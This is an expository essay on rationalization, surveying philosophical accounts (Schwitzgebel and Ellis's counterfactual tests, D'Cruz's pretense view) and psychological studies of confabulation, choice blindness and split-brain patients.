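Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe an experiment by Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner that suggests how a distorting factor can change a standard. Participants evaluated college applicants who had either high entrance-test scores and mediocre school records or the reverse. Photographs showed some applicants as Black and some as white. Participants who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rate the Black applicants lower. When asked which qualification mattered more in general, they tended to choose the one on which the Black applicant was weaker. Either opinion is reasonable, so the evidence of bias is that the opinion changed with the applicant. Because this is a pattern across a group, it can't show which participants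 were rationalizing.

### Two counterfactual tests

Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two tests for deciding whether someone has rationalized. Each asks what she would have thought if something had been different.

- **Counterfactual Test A** removes the justifications she gave. It points to rationalization if she would have stayed about as confident anyway, either by giving another justification or by no longer trying to give one.
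- **Counterfactual Test B** removes her preference for the conclusion. It points to rationalization if she would then not have regarded the same justifications as good enough to support that much confidence.

Dana's reasoning looks bad on both tests. If the papers had been dry, she would probably have found another excuse and been just as sure of herself. If she had not wanted the $20, she would not have thought that a couple of wet newspapers settled the matter, just as she would not have excused a stranger. But replacing Dana with a stranger changes more than her preference, because the stranger may never have bought a wet newspaper and so may have no grievance to set against the $20. Test B is fair only if the stranger has the same history of wet papers.

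Jonathan Haidt's studies of "moral dumbfounding" come close to running Test A in a laboratory. Participants hear about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of birth control, and are happier for it. Most say it was wrong. In Haidt's telling, a participant may begin with the risk of birth defects, move on to harm to the relationship when the interviewer reminds her about the birth control, and finally say that she can't explain why it is wrong but knows that it is. She stays confident as each justification fails and then gives up on justifying her view, which Test A explicitly allows for. Haidt thinks disgust is responsible. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that the results are controversial, and passing Test A doesn't by itself show that her original judgement was a poor one.

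This is one reason they call the tests *diagnostic* and not *criterial*. A test is criterial if passing it is what makes someone a rationalizer. A diagnostic test only provides evidence, as a fever is evidence of an infection though people can have either without the other. Rationalizers do not always show the sign used in Test A, because even a strongly motivated person may abandon her conclusion if she can find nothing plausible to say for it. They do not always show the sign used in Test B either, because a biased search sometimes turns up an argument that an unbiased person would also accept.

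People who are not rationalizing can show both signs. Ellis (2016), in a post written with Schwitzgebel, points out that everybody knows it is normally wrong to take organs from an unwilling donor. Someone whose first argument for this fails can reasonably look for another and stay just as confident. Test A would flag this person, despite their good grounds for trusting their first judgement. For Test B, suppose a birdwatcher hopes the bird on the lake is a rare grebe. Her hope leads her to look up the markings, and she learns that a stripe on the neck is conclusive. She has identified the bird honestly, even though without the hope she would not have opened the book or thought that the stripe proved anything.

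Test A also explains why it is frustrating to argue with a rationalizer. In the same post, Ellis says that a person who gives her real reasons for a belief exposes both the belief and her grounds for it to criticism. A rationalizer's real grounds are never examined, so refuting her stated reason does little to weaken the belief. The same is true when she tries to criticize the belief herself.

### Reasoning backwards from the conclusion

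Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, describes the bias as a difference in direction. In his essay *Rationalization*, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and there are various signs of which one it is. A "curious inquirer", who doesn't yet know what the conclusion will be, writes down all the signs, weighs them, and then writes at the bottom of the page that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. A "clever arguer", who works for the highest bidder, starts by writing at the bottom that the diamond is in box B, and then chooses signs to list above it.

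The clever arguer knows what he is doing, so he is more like a barrister than like Dana. To get a rationalizer, one must imagine that he forgets who hired him, reads his own page and finds it convincing. (Fiery Cushman, in *Rationalization is rational*, describes a related reversal, from an action back to the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational.)

Starting from a conclusion is not always a mistake, as the mathematician shows, but Yudkowsky is stricter about this than Schwitzgebel and Ellis. He admits that scientists who set out to prove a pet hypothesis drive science forward. He still thinks it would be better if they tested it out of curiosity, with experiments that could change their beliefs in a direction they don't know in advance.

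A small calculation shows why the direction matters. Suppose Dana wonders whether the newspaper man has been cheating her, and at first thinks the claim that he has (P) is as likely to be true as false. She could remember ten things that bear on the question. Each of them, independently of the rest, has a 0.6 chance of favouring P if P is true and a 0.4 chance if P is false.

When one of these memories comes to her at random, it is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to favour P if P is true as if P is false. If it does favour P, multiplying her old odds by this number, the *likelihood ratio*, gives her new odds. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

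Now suppose she searches all ten memories for any that favours P, and learns only that at least one does. She would find none only if all ten pointed the other way, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, if P is true, and 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, if P is false. She will therefore find at least one with a probability of about 0.9999 if the man is a cheat and about 0.994 if he is honest. The likelihood ratio is 0.9999/0.994, or about 1.006, so the probability of P rises from 50% to about 50.1%.

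The memory may be the same in both cases, and accurate. If Dana knew how she had come by it, she would give it almost no weight, because she was nearly certain to find a complaint against the man whether or not he was honest. But she doesn't notice that she was searching for complaints, so she treats the memory as one that just came to her, and moves to 60%. A one-sided search therefore does little harm to a person who knows about it and allows for it. The barrister can argue her client's case all day without becoming more convinced of it.

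Dana's error grows with the number of reasons. If three random memories all favoured P, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5³, or about 3.4, and P would be 77% likely. But suppose she found those three by going through all ten, and the other seven pointed to the man's honesty. Three memories for P and seven against give a ratio of 1.5³/1.5⁷, or about 0.2, and a probability of about 16%. She would be fairly confident of P even though her memories, taken together, count against it. Even with a biased search, she could have avoided this error by counting the memories she passed over, because each memory that favours honesty cancels one that favours cheating.

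In these examples Dana judges the strength of each memory correctly and is wrong only about how she found it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis say that the distorting factor also biases the assessment of reasons, and this can have a large effect even when each misjudgement is small. Suppose that five of the ten memories favour P and five don't, so she should stay at 50%. She considers all of them, but treats each favourable one as 10% stronger than it is (a ratio of 1.65) and each unfavourable one as 10% weaker (a ratio of 1.35 against P). The combined ratio is (1.65/1.35)⁵, or about 2.7, which raises her confidence in P to 73%.

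Ellis and Schwitzgebel (2018) call such small effects "micro-instances" of motivated reasoning. They can change how reliable a source seems, or how serious an objection has to be before a person looks into it. Someone who reviews her reasoning afterwards may find no step that looks wrong. Real considerations overlap, and nobody knows their likelihood ratios, so the figures here only illustrate how the errors build up.

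### Does a biased search already have an aim?

The 2017 definition doesn't mention an aim, but Schwitzgebel and Ellis explain it by saying that the person's desire to show that her conclusion is rational "motivates the search". The 2016 post describes reasoning whose aim is more to justify a conclusion than to find the truth. The 2015 definition required that the person try to justify her belief *in order to* make it appear rational. When a reader asked about this phrase, Schwitzgebel said that he didn't want to make the aim too conscious, and compared it to the way people habitually shift their weight as they walk.

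That is close to Ward Jones's sense of "goal", in which the body has the goal of staying warm. If Dana replaces each excuse as it fails, she passes his test and also shows the sign used in Test A. If "aim" means only this, a search that keeps correcting itself towards a favoured conclusion has an aim, and the two views describe the same behaviour in different words. Kunda's directional goals would fit either view.

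The views still differ on people who hold on to a conclusion without working to protect it. Haidt's participant stops giving reasons but is no less sure. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also count mere attachment to one's presuppositions, and a preference for sticking with one's first answer, as possible sources of bias. A person with such a bias may search lopsidedly and then stop. She keeps her belief but does nothing to protect it, and by Ward Jones's test she would not have a goal.

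They also disagree about whether establishing the conclusion has to serve some further purpose. On the hidden-aim view, Dana wants to believe that she may keep the money because the belief lets her feel innocent. If so, she should need her excuses less when she can feel good about herself in some other way. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention research suggesting that "self-affirmation" exercises, in which people reflect on something they value in themselves, can reduce defensiveness and rationalization. That is some evidence for a further purpose when a person's self-esteem is at stake. It is harder to imagine that such an exercise would make Mitchell more receptive to Kant.

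A biased search therefore seems to occur in more cases than a hidden aim does, and anyone who alleges a further aim needs separate evidence for it. The drawback of the broader view is that it makes rationalization harder to distinguish from ordinary prejudice. The commenter of 2007 would say that Mitchell, like the revolutionary, is merely reasoning badly. Schwitzgebel and Ellis can answer that Mitchell's dislike determines both his opinion and the arguments he gives for it. The disagreement over whether to call this "rationalization" is mostly about how to use the word.

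### Why expertise may not help

In 2007, Schwitzgebel began with Kant's suggestion that formal moral philosophy helps to counteract the influence of wishes on moral thinking. He worried that it might instead give people better tools for making excuses. Nine years later, he and Ellis argued that neither intelligence nor expertise offers much protection against rationalization. A clever person is better at spotting weak arguments, but also better at inventing arguments for what she already wants to believe. For example, an ethicist who wants to steal a library book could probably defend the theft under half a dozen moral theories.

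Striking evidence comes from *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), which compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged versions of the "trolley problem". In one, a person saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it will kill one. In another, he saves them by pushing a hiker into its path. When participants read about the switch first, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when they read about the push first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, even philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases.

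Wording affected the philosophers too. Participants chose between a safe programme and a risky one for dealing with a deadly disease or a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as how many people would "die", but only 32% did when equivalent outcomes were described as how many would "be saved". The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Half of the participants were told to think about other ways of describing the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, but this didn't reduce either effect. A guest post on Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, says that later work has confirmed the order effects in moral philosophers.

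A judgement that depends on the order of two stories is biased, but it is a rationalization only if the participant defends it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore also asked about general principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In an earlier study of theirs, 46% of philosophers endorsed this doctrine after seeing the cases in one order, and 62% after seeing them in the other. In the 2015 study, the corresponding figures were 59% and 62%. The difference was in the opposite direction from their prediction and too small to be meaningful.

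Other results from the same study look more like rationalization. Some participants read about a push, and others about a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor. Philosophers who had read about the push were less likely to say that harming someone face to face is better than harming him at a distance (22%, against 32% for the trapdoor). Non-philosophers who had read about the push were more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect (60%, against 50%), although the two cases don't differ in any way that matters to the doctrine. They may have wanted a principle that would justify their reaction to the push, or they may have trusted the reaction and inferred a principle from it, much as Dana soberly inferred that Julio could keep his change. These results are too mixed to support Ellis and Schwitzgebel's claim that philosophers are at least as likely as others to rationalize such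 judgements.

A study of ethicists' conduct by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust also bears on the claim. Ethicists' moral opinions should match their behaviour unusually well if they learn what is right and then do it, or if they are unusually good at adjusting their opinions to excuse what they already do. But ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields all showed similar low-to-moderate correlations between opinion and behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Ellis conclude that all three groups appeared to rationalize at about the same rate, but this correlation is a very indirect measure of rationalization. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that ethicists are especially good at rationalizing.

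Schwitzgebel and Ellis also suggested that intelligence might make people *more* biased, relying partly on work by the legal scholar Dan Kahan. He and his colleagues asked people to interpret a table of numbers about gun control. Those who were good with numbers did better, except when the right answer was unwelcome to their political side. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. Numerical ability helped about equally whether the answer was welcome or not, so it did not noticeably change the gap. This undermines Kahan's result but supports Schwitzgebel and Ellis's more modest claim that ability does not protect people from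 bias, at least for this kind of task.

Being on guard against bias doesn't seem to help much either. People tend to think they are less biased than others, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe how checking can make this worse, because a person who examines her reasoning and finds no sign of bias becomes more confident that she was objective. In the example of the ten memories, Dana could re-examine her three complaints for as long as she liked without learning anything about the seven memories she passed over.

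Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not think all moral reasoning is like this. Some people have accepted Peter Singer's argument that the well-off should give most of their wealth to charity, and presumably few of them wanted it to be true. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also accept that some methods of correcting for bias may work, especially hearing counterarguments and making predictions that could turn out false. Dana, for example, would do better to ask the newspaper man what he remembers than to think harder about the wet papers.

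## The view that the rationalizer is half pretending

So far, Dana has taken her excuses seriously, whether a hidden aim or a biased search produced them. But if a friend asked whether she honestly thought a couple of wet newspapers were worth nineteen dollars, she might redden and change the subject, and she would probably feel that she had known all along how weak the argument was. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization as performative pretense*, thinks this feeling is accurate, and that rationalizers know their reasons fall short even while they are giving them.

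### Why knowing should get in the way

If D'Cruz is right, it is puzzling that Dana's excuses could move her at all. Almost all philosophers who write about belief accept some version of what he calls *deliberative exclusivity*, the principle that nobody can, in full consciousness, decide what to believe on grounds they consider irrelevant to whether it is true. In Richard Foley's example, someone offers you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat. The offer gives you a good financial reason to believe it, but it won't persuade you that it is true.

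The principle is about what people can do, not what they ought to do, and it rules out less than it seems to. Someone who wrongly thinks that heavy objects fall faster in a vacuum can still rely on an object's mass to judge how fast it will fall, because she regards mass as relevant. The principle also allows wishes to influence belief indirectly. A job candidate who would interview better if she felt confident may look harder for signs of her own talent, and then be convinced by those signs rather than by her wish.

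D'Cruz says that two features of rationalization seem to conflict with this principle. Rationalizers know that their reasons don't establish the conclusion, yet they weigh those reasons explicitly and reach the conclusion through them. A husband who can't bear to think his wife is unfaithful, and for that reason alone believes she is faithful, doesn't raise this puzzle, because he never weighs any reasons.

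### The Dashwoods

D'Cruz's main example comes from the second chapter of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* (1811). Henry Dashwood, on his deathbed, asks his son John to look after his stepmother and three half-sisters. The four women have £10,000 between them, while John can expect another £4,000 a year. John promises to do everything in his power to make them comfortable, and privately decides to give each sister £1,000. D'Cruz says that the father recommended this amount, but in the novel John chooses it himself. The gifts would cost him nine months of his new income, and for days he is pleased at how easily he can spare the money. Then his wife, Fanny, asks him to think again.

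| What John means to give | What persuades him to give less |
|---|---|
| £3,000 (£1,000 to each sister) | The sisters will marry and the money will be gone, when his son Harry might one day need it for a large family. |
| £1,500 (£500 to each sister) | The sisters can live comfortably on what they already have, so it might be better to help their mother. |
| £100 a year to their mother for life | People with annuities never die, regular payments take away one's independence, and a regular income would only make the women spend more. |
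| £50 now and then | Henry can't have had money in mind, and the women will hardly be able to spend half of their £500 a year. |
| Help with moving, presents of fish and game, perhaps some furniture | The widow already has the good china, and Henry would have left the women almost everything if he could. |
| Neighbourly acts only | John is now satisfied. |

John gains from suggestions that sound considerate. He recommends the annuity by saying that the sisters would benefit from it as well as their mother. Fanny objects that if the widow lived another fifteen years, it would cost them as much as the £1,500. Although the widow is healthy and barely forty, John replies that she won't live half that long, so he must expect to pay less than £750.

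D'Cruz points out that some of the couple's reasons have no bearing on the question. Fanny complains that an annuity earns no gratitude, but John's promise didn't depend on anyone thanking him. Harry's interests matter, though the couple give them far too much weight. The theory that annuities prolong life is convenient because it is hard to check.

Even so, the Dashwoods can't use just any reason. D'Cruz remarks in *Rationalization is Imaginative* that he could not use the fact that the sky is blue to decide that cheating was all right. A rationalizer needs a conclusion she likes and a story she can imagine vividly enough to affect her feelings, and she may not find the two together. The story need not be fully consistent. Fanny says that Henry meant only small kindnesses, and shortly afterwards that he would have left the women nearly everything. The second claim makes the first hard to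 believe, but Austen calls the second "irresistible".

D'Cruz argues that Fanny is too shrewd, and the couple's evasions too elaborate, for them to be merely deluded. He adds that readers would not blame them if they were. The argument from blame is weak, since people also blame those who are careless about the truth. Austen also wrote the conversation so that readers would see through it, but that doesn't mean John does. Elsewhere in the chapter there is better evidence, as John doesn't correct Fanny when she says Henry was asking him to give away half his fortune, though he has only recently worked out that he can easily afford £3,000. But Kunda's account would explain this too, because John's wish to keep the money may have stopped the calculation from coming to mind.

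### Pretending to deliberate

D'Cruz's solution is that the Dashwoods are pretending. People can pretend that something is true even when they know it is false and so can't believe it. John acts as if his reasons were good enough, and he imitates the steps of an honest inquiry closely enough to become absorbed in the pretense. On this account he also ends up with a pretense rather than a belief, so he doesn't violate deliberative exclusivity, which limits only how people arrive at beliefs.

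This pretense affects John in many of the ways a belief would. It determines what he gives his sisters, and if somebody accused him of breaking his promise, he might feel genuine outrage. D'Cruz builds on the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who described self-deception as a kind of pretense. She observed that people usually keep what they pretend separate from what they believe, but that pretended ideas sometimes affect their feelings and behaviour, which she calls "contagion".

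An obvious objection is that people know when they are pretending. D'Cruz answers that a method actor can stop thinking about the fact that he is acting, although the actor, unlike John, decided beforehand to act. His other example is a first-year student who listens with rapt attention to a seminar called "Althusser and Death", understanding little and copying her stylish classmates. She realizes that she was pretending to be interested only years later, when she has found a subject she loves. Another possible reading is that she was mildly interested at the time and later discovered what stronger interest is like.

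D'Cruz concedes that readers may prefer to call rationalization "pretense-like". This hardly weakens his view, because he can still claim that the rationalizer has a standing belief that her evidence is inadequate, though she isn't thinking about that belief at the time. A person likewise knows her own telephone number while thinking about lunch.

### Other ways of mishandling evidence

In a second paper, D'Cruz describes Fred, an academic whose article a prestigious journal has rejected. The referees say that he hasn't supported his thesis, and Fred tells himself that his work is too original for them. They say that he ignores the relevant literature, and he decides that nobody can be expected to read everything. He then suspects that the referees are lazy or plan to steal his ideas.

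D'Cruz compares Fred with two people in an article by the philosopher Adam Elga. One is Elga's friend Daria, who believes in astrology. When Elga shows her studies that count against it, she admits that they are strong and that she has no evidence for astrology, but says she believes in it as much as ever because it makes her happy. The other is Elga himself, who has read research showing that most people overrate themselves. He lowers his opinion of himself whenever he thinks about this research, but the old opinion comes back as soon as he starts making dinner.

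D'Cruz calls Daria's belief intransigent and says that Elga waffles. Neither description fits Fred. He would never defend his article by saying that thinking well of it makes him happy. He has an answer to each of the referees' comments, and reading them closely doesn't lower his opinion of the article even for a moment.

A sincere but biased reader might behave the same way. D'Cruz replies that such a reader is still trying to find the truth, whereas Fred has already settled on his answer and wants only to make it plausible. D'Cruz would not be surprised if Fred avoided discussing the article with honest colleagues. Avoiding them would be some evidence that Fred expects his excuses to fail, although he might just find criticism painful. John Dashwood fits this description less well. He starts at £3,000 and seems content with several lower figures, so if anyone had settled on the answer in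 advance, it was Fanny.

D'Cruz also compares rationalizing to what Harry Frankfurt calls "bullshit". Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who declares that God guided the Founding Fathers. The orator doesn't care what his audience believes about history. He wants them to think he is a patriot, and he misleads them about what he is doing. D'Cruz suggests that rationalizers are "self-bullshitters", who need no other audience and who appear to be inquiring when they are really soothing their consciences.

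The comparison helps explain how a person can rationalize without telling herself anything false, as with the latecomer whose bus really was slow. But the orator may know that he is showing off, while a self-bullshitter has to be unaware that she is doing the same, and the comparison doesn't explain how she could be.

### How much does the rationalizer know?

D'Cruz and Schwitzgebel and Ellis are fairly close on whether a rationalizer can be pretending, although the weak and momentary acceptance that Schwitzgebel and Ellis require seems to exclude anyone who is. Schwitzgebel and Ellis allow the rationalizer's conclusion to be a "belief-like" attitude such as an expressed opinion, and D'Cruz agrees that John regards his reasons as sufficient for as long as he is rationalizing. The earlier definition in *A theory of rationalization* (2015) is harder to reconcile with D'Cruz's account, because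 its first condition is that the person believes the conclusion.

The disagreement is over what the rationalizer knows in the background. If the bias operates entirely outside awareness, as Schwitzgebel and Ellis think it may, D'Cruz's puzzle disappears, because deliberative exclusivity rules out only considerations that a person regards as irrelevant. A wish that lowers Dana's standards can make the wet newspapers seem relevant and sufficient.

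There may be no puzzle even about people who know that their reasons are weak, because a weak reason can still be relevant. Harry's interests are relevant to what John should give, so John could weigh them without violating exclusivity as D'Cruz states it. A conflict arises only if we also assume that nobody can knowingly believe something on inadequate evidence, which some philosophers deny. D'Cruz quotes one of them, Huddleston, who describes a woman named Mary who believes in God while fully aware that she has no evidence. D'Cruz leaves open whether her attitude is really a belief.

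*Is Self-Deception Pretense?* raises a related objection to Gendler's version of the view, arguing that she confuses the state of belief with the process of forming a belief. If the two are separate, John's conclusion could be a real belief even though he reached it by a process that had little to do with the truth.

D'Cruz suggests that rationalizers may drop the pretense when the stakes are high or when somebody questions them closely. A meat-eating student in his ethics class once argued that vegetarianism was immoral because other herbivores would starve if humans ate only plants. The student dropped the pretense as soon as a classmate asked, "Is that really what you think?"

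Suppose Dana would lose $1,000 if an impartial panel decided that she should have returned the $20 bill. She would probably return it. Someone who had been pretending would do this, but a sincere person might also want better evidence when a mistake would have worse consequences, as Mele says of Josh and his chocolate. Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, argues that theories like Mele's probably describe acceptance and not belief. If acceptance means being willing to act as though something were true, Dana could return the money and still believe she was entitled to it, so her change of behaviour would not show that she had been pretending. It would be stronger evidence of pretence if she could say at once what was wrong with her excuses.

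Awareness may also come in degrees. D'Cruz describes a detective who honestly follows every lead except those that point to his own son, which he dismisses for some weak reason. In another of D'Cruz's examples, a married couple discuss whose parents are frailer when they are really negotiating whose parents to visit next. The ailments they mention are real, and the argument would end if one parent urgently needed bypass surgery.

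The rationalizer's awareness may also change over time. Wei (2020), in *The role of pretense in the process of self-deception*, keeps Gendler's idea that pretense matters but revises her claim that the self-deceived person merely pretends. If pretense is part of the process of self-deception but not of its result, Dana could half know at the newsstand that she was making excuses and sincerely believe them by the evening. D'Cruz also allows for this change, since he worries that habitual rationalizers without honest friends will end up deluded.

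### What "unaware" has to mean

According to the working definition, a rationalizer is unaware that giving her reasons serves an end other than truth. Given D'Cruz's challenge, the definition must specify exactly what she is unaware of.

- **The aim.** Dana might not know that she wants to feel innocent.
- **The influence of the aim.** She might know that she wants to feel innocent, but not notice that this wish affects which reasons occur to her and how easily they satisfy her.
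- **The weakness of the reasons.** She might think that a couple of wet newspapers really do settle the matter.

The definition should not require the rationalizer to be unaware that her reasons are weak. That requirement would exclude Fred and the Dashwoods if D'Cruz is right about them. It would also exclude anyone who seizes on a sound argument because it is welcome, since a sound argument has no weakness to be unaware of.

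Requiring the rationalizer to be unaware of the aim is also too strict. A man who has bought an expensive camera may admit that he likes to feel sensible about money and still sincerely explain that the camera will pay for itself. Unlike a barrister, who knows that her fee determines which side she argues, he doesn't notice how his wish to feel sensible is affecting his argument. If he noticed it while he was talking, he would have to stop or carry on insincerely.

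The definition therefore holds if "unaware" means that a person doesn't notice, while giving her reasons, that the aim is shaping them. D'Cruz can accept this, because he says that a rationalizer "slips into pretending" without attending to it. But "unaware" can't mean that she is unable to notice, since John might admit everything if an honest friend pressed him. This leaves no sharp line between rationalizing and lying. If Dana carries on, she gets closer to lying the more clearly she sees what she is doing.

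## The view that people are honestly mistaken about themselves

Dana buys her newspaper from the same man every morning, although a woman sells the same papers across the street. If a friend asked why, Dana might say that he is friendlier. The real cause could be that his stand is on her right as she leaves the station. She would be wrong about herself, but she would gain nothing from the mistake and have no reason to resist correction.

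D'Cruz thinks that rationalizers know more than they notice. Other writers think that people know very little about the causes of their own behaviour, and that many supposed rationalizations are innocent mistakes about those causes. On their view, a person explains her behaviour as an outsider would, by looking at what she did and at the circumstances, and settling on a likely cause. She is often right. When she is wrong, she confabulates, sincerely mistaking a guess for a memory.

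### Learning one's attitudes from one's behaviour

The psychologist Daryl Bem based his *self-perception theory*, developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, on inferences of this kind. According to Bem, people learn what they feel and believe partly by observing their own behavior and its circumstances. The weaker or vaguer their inner feelings are, the more they rely on evidence that anyone else could see.

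Tanner and colleagues (2008) sat each participant with someone secretly working for the researchers, who ate only goldfish crackers or only animal crackers. Participants tended to eat more of the same kind, without realizing that they were copying, and afterwards said that they preferred it. They may have reasoned that they must like what they had just been eating.

Bem explained Festinger and Carlsmith's result in the same way. The people who came to rate the boring task more highly had been paid one dollar to praise it. An outsider who heard someone praise a task for so little would probably conclude that the speaker had enjoyed it, whereas twenty dollars would be enough to explain the praise. If the speaker draws the same conclusion about himself, his rating will rise even if he has no wish to seem consistent.

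Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell on whether people notice when their opinions change. Participants wrote essays against their own opinions, under conditions that usually shift people's opinions towards the position they argue for. The researchers then asked them what they had thought when they recorded their views a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately. The essay writers had changed their minds substantially but said they had held their new opinions all along.

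Somebody with a hidden aim of seeming consistent would benefit from forgetting her old opinion, so this experiment doesn't favour Bem's theory over its rivals. But Kunda's evidence that attitude change depends on arousal counts against his theory. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper told some participants that a pill would make them feel tense. These participants could blame the pill for their discomfort, and they did not show the usual change of attitude. Bem's theory is more convincing when there is no discomfort to relieve, as with the crackers.

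### What people can report about their own minds

Nisbett and Wilson made the broader claim that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, it comes to mind at once, but you can't say how you found it. Nisbett and Wilson think that judging and choosing are similar, except that people readily explain these processes even though they can't observe them. They get their explanations from general theories about what causes what. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why anyone enjoys parties, and then checked that the guests weren't people he disliked.

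In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, 52 passers-by chose among identical pairs of stockings, and they picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may hold off on choosing the articles they see first. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

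In another study, memorizing certain word pairs doubled the chance, from 10% to 20%, that participants would later give a particular answer in a word-association task, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

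Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested where the explanations come from. Women read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her a superb academic record, mentioned a serious car accident, or said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities, then estimated how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would influence somebody. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

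| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | –0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic success should count, but observers were just as accurate (0.98). For the other qualities, readers and observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

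The correlations use group averages, however, so they don't show whether a reader who was unusually put off by the coffee also said so. A later reanalysis of the same data found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own mental processes. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argue more generally that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also said that their studies did not rule out accurate reports of such processes in some circumstances, such as after training or when someone interrupted a person in the middle of a decision.

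More recent work is also less pessimistic. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies of choices between options that differ in several ways, such as homes to rent. They inferred from each person's choices how she was making them, and compared this with her own account. Morris presents the results as a challenge to the view that people have little insight into how they decide. But Nisbett and Wilson already expect people to be right when the true causes are obvious, such as the rent. To refute them, people's accounts would have to be accurate and also better than a well-informed observer's guesses.

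### Defending a choice that one did not make

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group's choices, but not which shoppers it influenced. Somebody who chose the right-hand pair might have chosen it anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

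Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure was no more than 26% even counting everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed something. Participants were no better at noticing the switch when the two women looked less alike. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but were too polite to mention it.

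Raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had switched found the explanations for switched and unswitched photographs equally emotional, detailed and confident. Some participants praised a feature that only the woman they hadn't chosen had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so these explanations can't be true. Others cited the smile of the woman they had chosen while holding a picture of a solemn one, so they still remembered something about their real choice. Many descriptions would have fitted either face.

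Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall 2010) reports a similar result for jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when cinnamon-apple jam was switched for bitter grapefruit, or mango tea for one that smelled of Pernod.

The participants gained nothing obvious by defending the wrong face or the wrong jam. They knew they had chosen something, had a photograph in front of them, and looked for what was attractive about it, much as Bem would expect. Their explanations resembled those people gave when nobody had tricked them. This similarity doesn't establish that people invent their reasons in both cases, a radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, because an accurate explanation can sound like an invented one.

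### The interpreter in the left hemisphere

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga reached a similar view by studying split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains, usually to treat severe epilepsy. An experimenter can then show something to the right hemisphere without the information reaching the left hemisphere, which normally controls speech.

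Parks-Stamm, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2010), in *Making sense of one's actions in an explanatory vacuum*, describe a patient whose right hemisphere saw an instruction to walk. The patient stood up and, when the experimenter asked why, said something like "I wanted a soda" and believed it. In Gazzaniga's best-known experiment, with Joseph LeDoux, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw while his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. From a set of pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. He explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

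Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constantly produces causal explanations from whatever information is available. In healthy people it usually has enough information to produce correct explanations, so its work becomes noticeable only when information is missing.

Wanting a soda is an ordinary, respectable reason for standing up, but not an especially flattering one. The patients are therefore good evidence that a false explanation can feel like a memory and serve no purpose beyond making sense of what happened. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens to other people, whose left hemispheres are still connected to the rest of the brain.

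### Explaining a goal that one does not know about

Dana's excuses have more to do with what she wants than with where a newspaper stand is. The experiments closest to her case try to give people a goal without their knowledge and examine how they make sense of what they did. Gabriele Oettingen and colleagues say that a person is in an *explanatory vacuum* when she has behaved in a way that calls for an explanation and can't find one. In a 2006 study, they gave some participants the goal of being combative with a partner, either openly or by *priming*, which means exposing people to words or other cues connected with the goal. Only the primed participants felt worse afterwards, while those who had knowingly adopted the goal could explain their behaviour.

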